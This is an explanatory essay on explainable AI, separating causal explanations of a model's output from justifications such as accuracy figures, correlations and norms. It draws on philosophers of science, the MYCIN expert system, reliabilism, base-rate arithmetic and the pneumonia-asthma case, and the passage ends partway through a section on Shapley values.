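# Justification versus explanation: giving reasons to believe an answer instead of the causes behind it

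## What a "why" question can ask for

In research on artificial intelligence, an explanation is an account of what caused a system's output, and a justification is an account of why someone should believe or accept that output. A justification may or may not mention the causes. Someone who asks "why did I get this answer?" can receive either one and easily mistake it for the other, since both tend to start with "because".

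Philosophers of science distinguished justification from explanation before the distinction mattered for computers. It became a practical matter in the 1970s, when researchers built medical advice programs that could respond to a typed "why". It became one again with machine learning, whose models work out their own rules from data and are often too complex for anyone to read. The field that tries to make such systems understandable is called explainable AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach that field, loosely defines explainable AI as an agent revealing the causes underlying its own or another agent's decisions. Read strictly, this definition excludes justification. Yet Miller's list of applications of explanation starts with "justifying autonomous agent behaviour", so even a careful author does not keep the two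 terms separate.

### Four replies to one applicant

Suppose that a bank uses a model to score loan applications and lends to anyone who scores 600 or more. A woman applies, the model gives her 580, and the bank refuses her. She asks why. The bank could give her any of these replies, and all of them could be true:

- "Your existing debts took 50 points off your score. Without them you would have been above the cutoff."
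- "The model is right in 95% of cases."
- "People with short job tenure default more often."
- "Our policy is not to lend at this level of debt."

The reply about her debts answers the question "what made the model give this score?" It also fits how people normally ask for explanations. According to Miller's survey, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of accepting her. The reply could also help her notice a mistake, such as the model counting a loan she paid off last year.

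"The model is right in 95% of cases" answers the different question of why anyone should believe the model's output. The sentence contains nothing about her, so the bank could send it unchanged to every applicant, including the ones it accepted.

The reply about job tenure is about borrowers, and it answers the question "what about people like her should lead us to expect a default?" The model may give job tenure no weight, in which case the reply is true but unrelated to her score. The reply also doesn't explain why people who have just started a job default more often. Miller reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are also given its cause.

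The policy reply answers the question "what makes it right for the bank to refuse?" It also explains the refusal if the policy helped cause it, but the applicant can't tell that from the reply, which would be worded the same either way. If the bank's programmers wrote the debt limit into the system, the policy did cause the refusal. If the model learned its weights from old loan records, and a bank officer noticed afterwards that the refusal happened to agree with the policy, the policy played no part in it.

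### Causes and reasons to believe

In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel divided why-questions into two types. Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question, such as why the planets move in elliptical orbits, takes it for granted that they do and wants to know what accounts for it. A reason-seeking question, which Hempel also calls epistemic, is a request for evidence that a claim is true, without assuming that it is. For example, a listener might ask "why?" when someone asserts that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic. Hempel suggests a clearer wording: why should one believe that the hurricane will do so?

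A predictive model's output is both an event and an assertion, so a "why" question about it can ask for its causes or for reasons to believe it. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 580, which indicates that she is likely to default. She might ask "Why did the model predict I would default?" to find out what caused the score, or "Why would I default?" to find out what evidence supports the prediction, which may be true or false. In conversation, people switch between these questions without noticing.

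Hempel gave a formal account of answers to the explanation-seeking question. In its simplest version, an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises are statements of particular fact, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, and whose conclusion, E, describes the event. His example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who noticed while washing up that soap bubbles came out from under the rims of tumblers he had just taken from hot suds, grew for a while and then shrank back. The particular facts are that the glasses were hot, they had trapped cool air and a soap film had formed at the rim. The laws govern gases and the exchange of heat. Together, the facts and laws imply that the air would first expand and later contract, and the bubbles with it.

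Hempel's explanations require laws rather than accidental generalisations, and he separates the two with a test from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Only a law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The law about gases implies that this cylinder of oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it. But even if every member of a certain school board is bald, it does not follow that Robert Crocker would be bald if he joined. In the loan case, the scoring formula and the cutoff serve as the laws, and the applicant's entries are the particular facts. The formula passes Goodman's test because, unlike the accuracy figure, it determines what she would have scored with smaller debts.

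Hempel argues that any adequate explanation of an event also gives grounds for believing that the event took place, because it shows that the event was to be expected, but that grounds for believing something need not explain it. For example, measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day without explaining why it varies.

The philosopher Michael Scriven disputed the claim that an explanation must give grounds for expecting what it explains. Syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a disease of the brain, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to an earlier syphilis infection. But few people with syphilis ever develop paresis, so the infection gave no grounds for expecting it. Hempel answers that the infection therefore cannot be the whole explanation, just as buying a ticket does not explain why a man won the Irish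 sweepstakes. He makes the same argument about skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation. Such radiation often doesn't cause cancer, so a full explanation has to add that this person was sensitive to it. Everyday talk seems closer to Scriven's view, since most people would accept the radiation as the cause without asking for more.

A more important gap for the applicant remains even if Hempel is right. An explanation of the event gives grounds for believing that the event happened, but it need not give grounds for believing the assertion. If the model subtracts points from everyone whose surname begins with a certain letter, that fact fully explains her low score but gives no reason to think she will default.

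A falling barometer is the standard example of evidence that is not a cause. When the needle drops, a storm is probably on its way. But a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, and holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm. One can therefore cite the barometer to answer "why should I believe there will be a storm?" but not "why was there a storm?"

Hempel discusses a similar medical case. Koplik spots, small whitish spots on the inside of the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, and a doctor who sees them can predict the fever. Hempel grants that we would not want to say that the patient developed a fever *because* he had the spots. He suggests that we may hesitate only because we doubt that the link is a strict law, since a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. He leaves open whether every adequate prediction could also serve as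 an explanation. A simpler explanation for our hesitation is that the spots are an effect of the infection, and effects do not explain their causes or each other, however strict the link between them.

A "why" question about a prediction can ask for two sorts of cause. The *cause of the output* is whatever in the system and its input produced the answer, such as the entry for debts and the weight the formula gives it. The *cause of the outcome* is whatever in the world makes the predicted event happen, such as the lost job, illness or divorce that leads to a default. A model can predict defaults very well from features that cause none of them, much as a sailor can predict storms from a barometer. So a correct explanation of the applicant's score may tell her nothing about why people default, and vice versa.

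### Three senses of justification

So far "justification" has covered several different things, and at least three of them need keeping apart.

A "why" question can ask for evidence that the answer is true. The accuracy figure and the remark about job tenure are evidence of this kind. Both answer Hempel's epistemic question, and one can test them by looking at what happened to earlier borrowers.

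A "why" question can also ask for a norm that makes the decision right. This is separate from whether the applicant will default, because the bank might be certain that she would repay and still have a duty to refuse her, or expect her to default and still have a duty not to use the information behind that expectation. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood at a donation van because he knows that the service will test it. That reason explains his act very well but doesn't make it right, since he could have gone to his doctor and put nobody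 at risk.

A machine's decision can also have an explanation without a justification. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Everyone can see exactly why it ranks a patient as it does, and they trust it less because the complete explanation shows that there is no justification. In a discussion that Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the computer scientist Ed Felten said that people may understand how an algorithm works and still ask how its workings are consistent with a legal or moral code.

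Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. On their view, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should hear about need, the chances of a successful transplant, or the refusal to take race into account. This is persuasive when the complaint is about the rule, but much less so when it is about a mistake. The applicant whose old loan is still in the bank's file may agree entirely with the policy on debt. But the policy does not apply to her, and she can find that out only from an account of what went into her score. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to rest on the decision process as well as on the pattern of results, but showing that a process is generally sound does not reveal an error in one file.

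The last sense is a story that makes the decision look right, which is what "rationalisation" usually means. Babic and colleagues apply the word to the case of Steve, whom a lender's model has turned down. An algorithm then builds a much simpler model that would also have turned him down, and reports the simple model's factors to him as the reason. This account may match what the lender's model did to some degree or hardly at all, however convincing Steve finds it. Evidence fails if the figures are wrong, and a norm fails if it is bad or does not apply, but a story that only has to make the decision look right fails when the listener stops believing it.

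The wording of a reply doesn't show which of these it is. "Our policy is not to lend at this level of debt" can state a sound norm, or it can be something an employee said to end the phone call.

### How the word changed its meaning

In older literature on AI, "justification" meant something much closer to a causal explanation. The usage comes from expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections.

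Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which the program MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and prints the relevant rule. A second WHY shows that this matters for determining whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third shows that the overall goal of the questions is to find the organisms causing the infection. To answer each WHY, MYCIN looks up which rule contains its current goal and what that rule would let it conclude.

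These replies were explanations in the strict sense, because they reported the rules the program was running, but they gave no reason to think the rules were good. Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. Asked why it ruled out the drug for a six-year-old, a system of this kind can cite only the rule and the patient's age. The student wants to know what is wrong with tetracycline. The drug binds into growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put that into the program because it could give the right advice without it.

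Clancey calls this missing medical chain the *justification* of the rule. He distinguishes four kinds, based on the identifying properties of a class (such as a genus of bacteria), a causal process, a commonplace fact about the world, or a definition within medicine. Most of these only require stating the property or fact. Causal rules need much more, and Clancey wrote a program to supply it for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program restated the data in each rule as steps in the usual course of an infection. For a rule that linked alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

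In the terms used above, MYCIN's own replies gave the cause of the output, while Clancey's justifications gave the cause of the outcome. Clancey says he uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, meaning to make something clear more than to vindicate it. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had a cause but no justification. The program often considered one hypothesis before another only because someone had typed in the rules in that order. That explanation was true and complete, but a student could learn no medicine from it.

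A justification can be useful without being true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember to suspect bacterial meningitis when the glucose level in the spinal fluid is low. Clancey notes that biologists have since discredited this account, but that it still works as a memory aid. A justification also doesn't have to be what the expert had in mind. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed every day, the physicians very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively.

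Ten years later, Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that in the 1970s his group took the explanation of a rule to be objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By then he regarded such explanations as design rationales written after the fact, which help later readers see why somebody wrote the rule but do not prove it correct.

Machine learning completed the change in what "justification" means. A learned model often has no rule to justify, and no rule author to ask, as there was for the tetracycline rule, so the word has come to apply to individual decisions. Biran and Cotton, in a 2017 passage that Mueller and colleagues quote, write that as AI systems act with more autonomy, "justifying these decisions will only become more crucial". In 1983, a justification was supposed to give more causal detail than the program could. In this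 later usage, it gives reasons why a decision is a good one and need not describe how the system reached it. Babic and colleagues therefore see nothing wrong in composing a justification after the decision, because it isn't meant to report what caused the decision.

A justification in the newer sense can therefore fully convince people without teaching them anything. A patient who asks why a drug is right for her and hears that the best physicians prescribe it has gained a reason to take it, but she has learned nothing about what the drug does or when those physicians would withhold it. In a review for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, Mueller and colleagues (including Clancey) write that explanation aims partly at persuasion, but that persuasion should come only as a consequence of understanding how the system works, what mistakes it can make and what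 safety measures surround it.

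## Citing a system's accuracy as the reason for its answer

The bank gives the applicant evidence that her score is correct when it replies that its model is right in 95% of cases. How strongly that figure supports any single answer depends on an inference that people usually don't state.

### From a success rate to one answer

The bank first measures the model's accuracy by running it on past loans with known outcomes and counting the correct predictions. If the model gets k out of n loans right, its success rate is k/n. The bank then assumes that the new applicant comes from the same population as those borrowers and that nothing about her makes a mistake more or less likely. From the success rate and this assumption, it infers that the model's prediction about her is correct with a probability of about k/n. Philosophers call this move from a frequency in a group to a probability for one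 member *direct inference*.

The accuracy measurement is the easiest part to get right, because more data improves it. If the model was right about 190 of 200 loans, its measured accuracy is 95%, but by the usual statistical margin the true rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%. With 10,000 loans, the margin shrinks to less than half a percentage point either way.

More data of the same kind doesn't support the assumption that the applicant is like the people in the bank's records. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If its records contain only people who scored 600 or more, the model predicted repayment for all of them, and "right in 95% of cases" means only that 95% repaid. The bank checked no predictions of default, which is the kind the applicant received. To learn how often its refusals are correct, the bank would have to lend to some people below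 the cutoff and see whether they repay. The assumption can also fail over time, since a model that did well on loans from good years may do much worse in a recession.

### Reliabilism and opaque systems

According to *reliabilism*, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, someone who has only a system's track record to go on can still be justified in believing its answer. In the version that Alvin Goldman published in 1979, a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) states that if S's believing p at time t results from a reliable process m, then S's belief in p at t is justified. S doesn't need to know how m works. Most people cannot say how their eyes and brain turn light into the sight of a bus, but they are justified in believing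 that a bus is coming.

Goldman uses an espresso machine to show why reliability matters for the next case. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine that you will still have tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. You have no such assurance if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of an epidemic simulation. In their version, called *computational reliabilism*, m is the simulation and p is a statement about its results.

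They also add a requirement. For Goldman, a process only has to *be* reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek object that this leaves no room for the work scientists put into testing their simulations, so they ask a researcher who calls a method reliable to give reasons. They list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
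- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- the record of which techniques have succeeded and failed before;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and their contacts, the other representing whole regions and the travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional one had 5–10% more of the population infected. The agreement on timing is a reason to think that neither model's predicted peak date is an accident of its design. But the methods that supply such reasons need to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of support ends.

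Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine an opaque system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can follow how it calculated it.

They also argue that trying to look inside the system leaves the doctor no better off. If a second program draws a heatmap of the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced the system's answer, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, then a reason to believe whatever supports it, and so on. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, doubts that this regress applies to every method of explanation. Some methods, such as those that replace the system with a simple approximation, are not reliably faithful to it. But a counterfactual explanation,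 which gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output, correctly describes part of the system's behaviour, and one can confirm it by making the change and running the system again.

Durán and Jongsma hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its output, and that this justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the warning and say that they are putting safety first.

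### More than a track record

A reliabilist should also not accept every high test score as a justification. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) writes that reliability requires more than a track record, because a reliable system has a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. His example of a good score that justifies nothing is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC, which Durán takes to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. An AUC of 0.954 means that the network would correctly rank a random pair of photographs, one from each group, 95.4% of the time. This differs from the share of correct answers, but Durán's argument works with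 either reading.

Wu and Zhang checked whether the network was merely memorising its data. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The original network had therefore learned some real pattern in the photographs. Durán objects that criminality is a social and legal category, and nothing known about it supports inferring it from a face. Someone who believed that a stranger was a criminal because this network classified them as one would not be justified, however accurate it was on the test.

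This seems right, but it requires a concession from the reliabilist. To reject the network, Durán has to know that it bases its output on faces, and that is knowledge about the cause of the output, even if it is very coarse and doesn't require looking at the network's internal calculations. A person who heard only "95% accurate" could not tell this system from a good one. So the accuracy figure alone, which is all the bank's applicant gets, is a weaker justification than the one computational reliabilism describes. That justification would also need tests on suitable cases and some expert judgement that the inputs are sensibly connected to the answer.

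### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already relies on treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing some treatments because a theory explained why they ought to work, before anyone had tested them properly. London concludes that where medicine understands little about the underlying causes, it should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because doing so could lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

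Human judgement isn't a safe fallback either. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports that Boris Babic, who co-wrote *Justifiability and AI*, made a related comparison to prescription drugs. Patients don't understand the biochemistry, he said, but take the drugs because they trust the regulatory process behind them.

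Buijsman objects to London's comparison of diagnostic systems with aspirin, because a diagnostic system does the work of a decision-maker, while aspirin is something people make decisions about. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it for this patient, perhaps because it has helped others with similar symptoms and trials support it. This objection is only partly convincing, since the doctor's reason is itself largely lithium's track record, and Buijsman allows that reliability may be what patients really value in a doctor.

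A drug trial also differs from an accuracy test in that it supports a causal claim. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a difference in recovery between the groups is evidence of what the drug does. The doctor learns that the drug makes patients more likely to recover, though she doesn't learn how. An accuracy test shows only a correlation between a system's outputs and what turned out to be true, like the one between a falling barometer and storms. Researchers could run a randomised trial of a diagnostic system too, by letting chance decide which patients' doctors may use it. A good result would be a strong reason to adopt the system, which is the conclusion London wants to support, but it wouldn't show why the system gave a particular patient her diagnosis.

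### When 95% is the wrong number

An overall success rate is an average, and it can be correct while being badly wrong for some of the people who hear it. Suppose that a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 900 are common and 100 are rare. It gets 98% of the common cases right and 68% of the rare ones:

0.98 × 900 + 0.68 × 100 = 882 + 68 = 950

A system that makes 18 mistakes on 900 common cases and 32 on 100 rare ones is 95% accurate overall. A person with a rare case is told 95%, but the accuracy for cases like hers is 68%. Rare cases are a tenth of the total but account for nearly two thirds of the errors. Collecting more cases in the same proportions would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

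If neither she nor the bank can tell which cases are rare, 95% is still the best figure for her. Once she learns that hers is rare, she should use 68%. She could narrow the group further, to rare cases from her region or rare cases of her age, but the success rate for a smaller group is less certain because it is based on fewer cases. With 100 rare cases, the margin of error around 68% is already about nine percentage points either way, and a group containing only her case has no rate to measure. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the *reference class problem*.

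Reliabilism faces its own version of this problem, which epistemologists call the generality problem. The same answer comes from both "scoring applications", which is 95% reliable, and "scoring unusual applications", which is 68% reliable. Reliabilists have to specify which process's reliability determines whether believing the answer is justified. Choosing the narrowest process for which somebody has good evidence of reliability is natural, but it makes a person's justification depend on how finely the testers happened to sort their data.

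Durán mentions a related worry, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, about mistakes that are very serious but too rare to affect a system's score. The system could reduce both problems by reporting how uncertain it is about each case. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, accept a commentator's suggestion that such estimates could count towards a system's reliability, together with other indicators. A person with a rare case might then see a warning instead of the system's average accuracy. But this helps only if the estimates are accurate for rare cases, and there are few such cases on which to check them.

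The average can also mislead when everyone belongs to the right group. Imagine a medical test with a *sensitivity* of 95%, which means that it comes out positive for 95% of people who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 95%, which means that it comes out negative for 95% of people who don't. If 1% of people have the condition, testing 10,000 people gives these results:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
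|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The test is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people, which is 95%. Of the 590 people with a positive result, however, only 95 have the condition, or about 16%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form. Writing p for the share of people who have the condition, the probability that a positive result is correct is

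(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

and with p = 0.01 this is 0.0095 / 0.059, or about 0.16.

The positive result is still informative, because it raises the probability of the condition from 1% to 16%, though not to 95%. A negative result is right more than 99.9% of the time. If a clinic used the same test on patients of whom 30% had the condition, a positive result would be right about 89% of the time. A "test" that called everybody healthy would be right for about 99% of the 10,000 people, so it would have a higher overall accuracy than the real test without detecting a single case.

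For the loan applicant, the relevant figure is how often the model is right *when it predicts default*. If defaults are uncommon, that figure may be far below 95%.

### Evidence about this case

Suppose a bank correctly tells a loan applicant that when its model predicts default for applicants like her, it is right 84% of the time. She can use that figure to judge how strongly to believe the prediction, but she still doesn't know which entry in her file led to it, whether that entry is correct, or what she could change.

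The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson examined a similar gap in the law in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In one of her cases, a taxi drives a woman off the road at night. The town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab operated six of the ten taxis out that night. On this evidence alone, it is more likely than not that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet most people feel that a court should not make Red Cab pay. They would feel differently if a witness reported seeing a red taxi, even if the witness was far from perfect.

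Thomson argues that the witness provides *individualized* evidence, which has an appropriate causal connection with the fact in question. If a red taxi caused the accident, its color helps explain why the witness reports a red one. Red Cab's six-in-ten share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident and would have been the same whichever taxi was responsible. A court that relied on the share could be right only by luck.

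A success rate is like the share of taxis. The bank's 84% would be the same whether the prediction about this applicant was right or wrong, and it would be the same if her file still listed a loan she had repaid. She therefore can't use the figure to find the mistake or to learn what would change the answer. To learn that, she would need to see the scoring formula, or change an entry and score the application again.

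Under Thomson's distinction, a machine's output can be individualized evidence rather than mere statistics, as the witness's report is. When a system detects a tumour in a scan, for example, the tumour may well have caused the pattern that produced the output. The system's accuracy then helps one decide how much weight to give the output, as an eyesight test does for a witness's report, but it isn't a second report of the tumour. A prediction of default is a harder case, because a future default can't cause a present score. At best the two have a common cause, such as heavy debt, and the applicant needs to know what went into the score to see whether they do.

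Her argument is also about what a court may do to someone, and it doesn't show that belief based on frequencies is irrational. Anyone who had to bet on the colour of the taxi should bet on red. A lender deciding on thousands of loans is in some ways more like the gambler than the court, since it cares about being right overall. But each applicant gets only one decision, and she bears the loss if it is wrong.

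### An accurate system and a correct decision

A system with a high success rate may still not lead to good decisions overall, because a person usually makes the decision after seeing the output. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) uses this point to argue that even if only outcomes matter, people who hold that view often have a reason to want explanations too.

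People can rely too little or too much on advice from an accurate system. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate and could revise their own. People without the system were right 55.5% of the time, and people with it 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Dell'Acqua found the opposite failure among 181 recruiters assessing 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and effort on the task.

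In a study by Yin and colleagues, the accuracy figure people heard had only a small effect on how often they agreed with a model. Participants who were told it was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told 60% agreed 75% of the time.

Buijsman also argues that knowing a system's reasoning helps people correct its mistakes. Someone who accepts every fact in her file may still object to how the system reasoned from them, but she needs to know the reasoning to do so. Developers, too, can make more targeted repairs if they know why a system failed. They can sometimes work from patterns in the errors alone, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but Buijsman expects most mistakes to be subtler.

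One reliabilist answer is that the paper addresses a different question. Buijsman asks whether it is right to use opaque systems in high-stakes decisions, and he says explicitly that he is not claiming that justified *belief* requires explanation. Durán and Jongsma had already separated the two questions. Someone can consistently hold that the doctor is justified in believing dose-AI and that the hospital should not let it set doses alone.

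A bolder answer is to count the user as part of the process. If recruiters become careless when they have a good system, the recruiter and system together are less reliable than the system alone, and a reliabilist should measure the combination. Durán's latest version moves toward this, since it covers how people use and maintain an algorithm as well as the program itself. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better final results despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one that people can explain.

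The reliabilist can also ask whether explanations would do any better. Buijsman reports that in most experiments, showing people feature importance scores or counterfactuals made little or no difference to their reliance on the system or their performance. He replies that the participants also got no better at predicting what the system would do, so these displays probably failed to explain it. In a few other studies, explanations designed to make the answer easy to check reduced overreliance. His reply is fair, but it makes his case depend partly on explanations that mostly do not exist yet, and he himself calls the evidence limited.

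His own proposal uses reliability to justify only some decisions. He describes a health insurer whose system scores claims and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without the system's help, so that a person can explain every rejection. The system's reliability is enough to justify the automatic payments, since nobody wants to contest an approved claim. In the bank's case, 95% accuracy might be enough for the people who get loans, but the woman with 580 would be entitled to a decision that somebody could explain.

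Measuring the accuracy of person and machine together is the reliabilist's best answer to Buijsman, and it helps a bank or hospital decide whether to adopt a system. It helps the applicant less, because a success rate for the whole lending process, including human staff, is still an average over many applicants.

### How convincing users find it

People can still find a statement about past performance persuasive. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl tested ways of explaining film recommendations from a system that uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict what someone will like. Users rated each of 21 displays on a seven-point scale. A simple chart of how similar users had rated the film came first, and a statement of how often the system had been right in the past came a close second.

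The chart at least contained information about the film, whereas the statement about past performance could have accompanied any film, including one the user would hate. Users rated how likely they would be to go and see the film, so the ratings measured how persuasive each display was, not whether users understood why the system had picked the film or would have enjoyed it. Herlocker and colleagues treated whether explanations help people choose better as a separate question, and described their work on it as initial explorations.

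## Citing a correlation instead of a cause

Unlike an accuracy figure, the bank's remark that people with short job tenure default more often concerns a fact about the applicant. But it leaves open why short tenure and default go together. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of explanation methods by about fifty researchers from several disciplines, list four ways in which a feature and an outcome can become correlated. In the loan case, they might look like this:

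- The feature causes the outcome. A gap between jobs may leave people with bills they never catch up on.
- The outcome causes the feature. People who have fallen behind on a loan may change jobs to earn more.
- Something else causes both. Young people tend to have short tenures and small savings.
- The selection of records creates the link. If the bank kept files on all borrowers with long tenures, but on those with short tenures only when they defaulted, short tenure would look dangerous even if it made no difference.

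The bank's records would support the same remark in all four cases, but the first is the only one in which staying longer in her job would make the applicant less likely to default.

### When a proxy adds nothing

A *proxy* is a feature that goes along with a cause without being that cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described a relation that many proxies have to the real cause: once you know the cause, the proxy adds nothing to the prediction. He called this *screening off*. A cause C screens off a feature X from an outcome Y if X on its own helps to predict Y, but

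P(Y | C, X) = P(Y | C)

The left side is the probability of Y given both C and X, and the right side is its probability given C alone.

Suppose that having no savings leads people to default, and that people without savings are also more likely to use a prepaid phone. A bank looks up how many of its 1,000 past borrowers defaulted:

| | Prepaid phone | Phone contract |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
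| Savings | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All borrowers | 45 of 300 (15%) | 50 of 700 (7%) |

People with prepaid phones default about twice as often as people with contracts. But the default rate is 20% among people with no savings and 5% among people with savings, whichever kind of phone they have. Savings therefore screen off the phone from default, just as air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that people with prepaid phones default more often, but signing a phone contract would not make her a safer borrower.

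However, screening off doesn't prove that a feature is only a proxy. If losing a job leads to default only by using up people's savings, then savings screen off the job loss too, even though the job loss is a cause of the default. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases. One has to know whether defaults would change if somebody changed the feature, for example by giving borrowers phone contracts or keeping them from losing their jobs.

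A model trained only to predict defaults will use proxies if they improve its predictions. If the application form has no question about savings, the model will predict better by using the phone than by ignoring it. Even if the form has that question, some people will answer it wrongly, so the phone will still add a little information. "You have a prepaid phone" can therefore correctly explain an applicant's score even though it is a false explanation of why people like her default.

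### The asthma patients

The best-known example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned readable rules from patient records, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

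Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that care more than offset the added danger. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the asthma pattern too, along with others that nobody had noticed.

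Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the pneumonia data. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, so a doctor can see how each one changes the predicted risk. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and because its contribution was visible, experts could remove it.

For a patient with asthma, "your risk score is low because you have asthma" correctly states a cause of the score. But it badly misstates why earlier patients with asthma survived, which was that they received intensive care. This differs from the phone example because asthma would still matter to the prediction once the care was known. Among patients who received the same care, those with asthma would presumably have died more often, so asthma would raise the predicted risk instead of lowering it.

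Asthma arguably helped these patients, since it got them into intensive care, but the prediction then holds only as long as doctors keep sending them there. If a hospital used the low scores to send patients with asthma home, it would remove the care that had made the scores low.

The correct explanation of the output was still useful to doctors, who knew enough about asthma to see that something was wrong. A patient without that knowledge could read the same explanation and conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia.

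### Dividing the credit for an output

Most models are harder to read than the one Caruana and colleagues built. To explain them, researchers often use *feature attribution*, which divides credit for an output among the input features. Many attribution methods rely on *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In machine learning, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

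To calculate the values, one adds the features one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it joins. The change can depend on which features have joined already, so one averages over every possible order. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Two features can join in only two orders, so the values are

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

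φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

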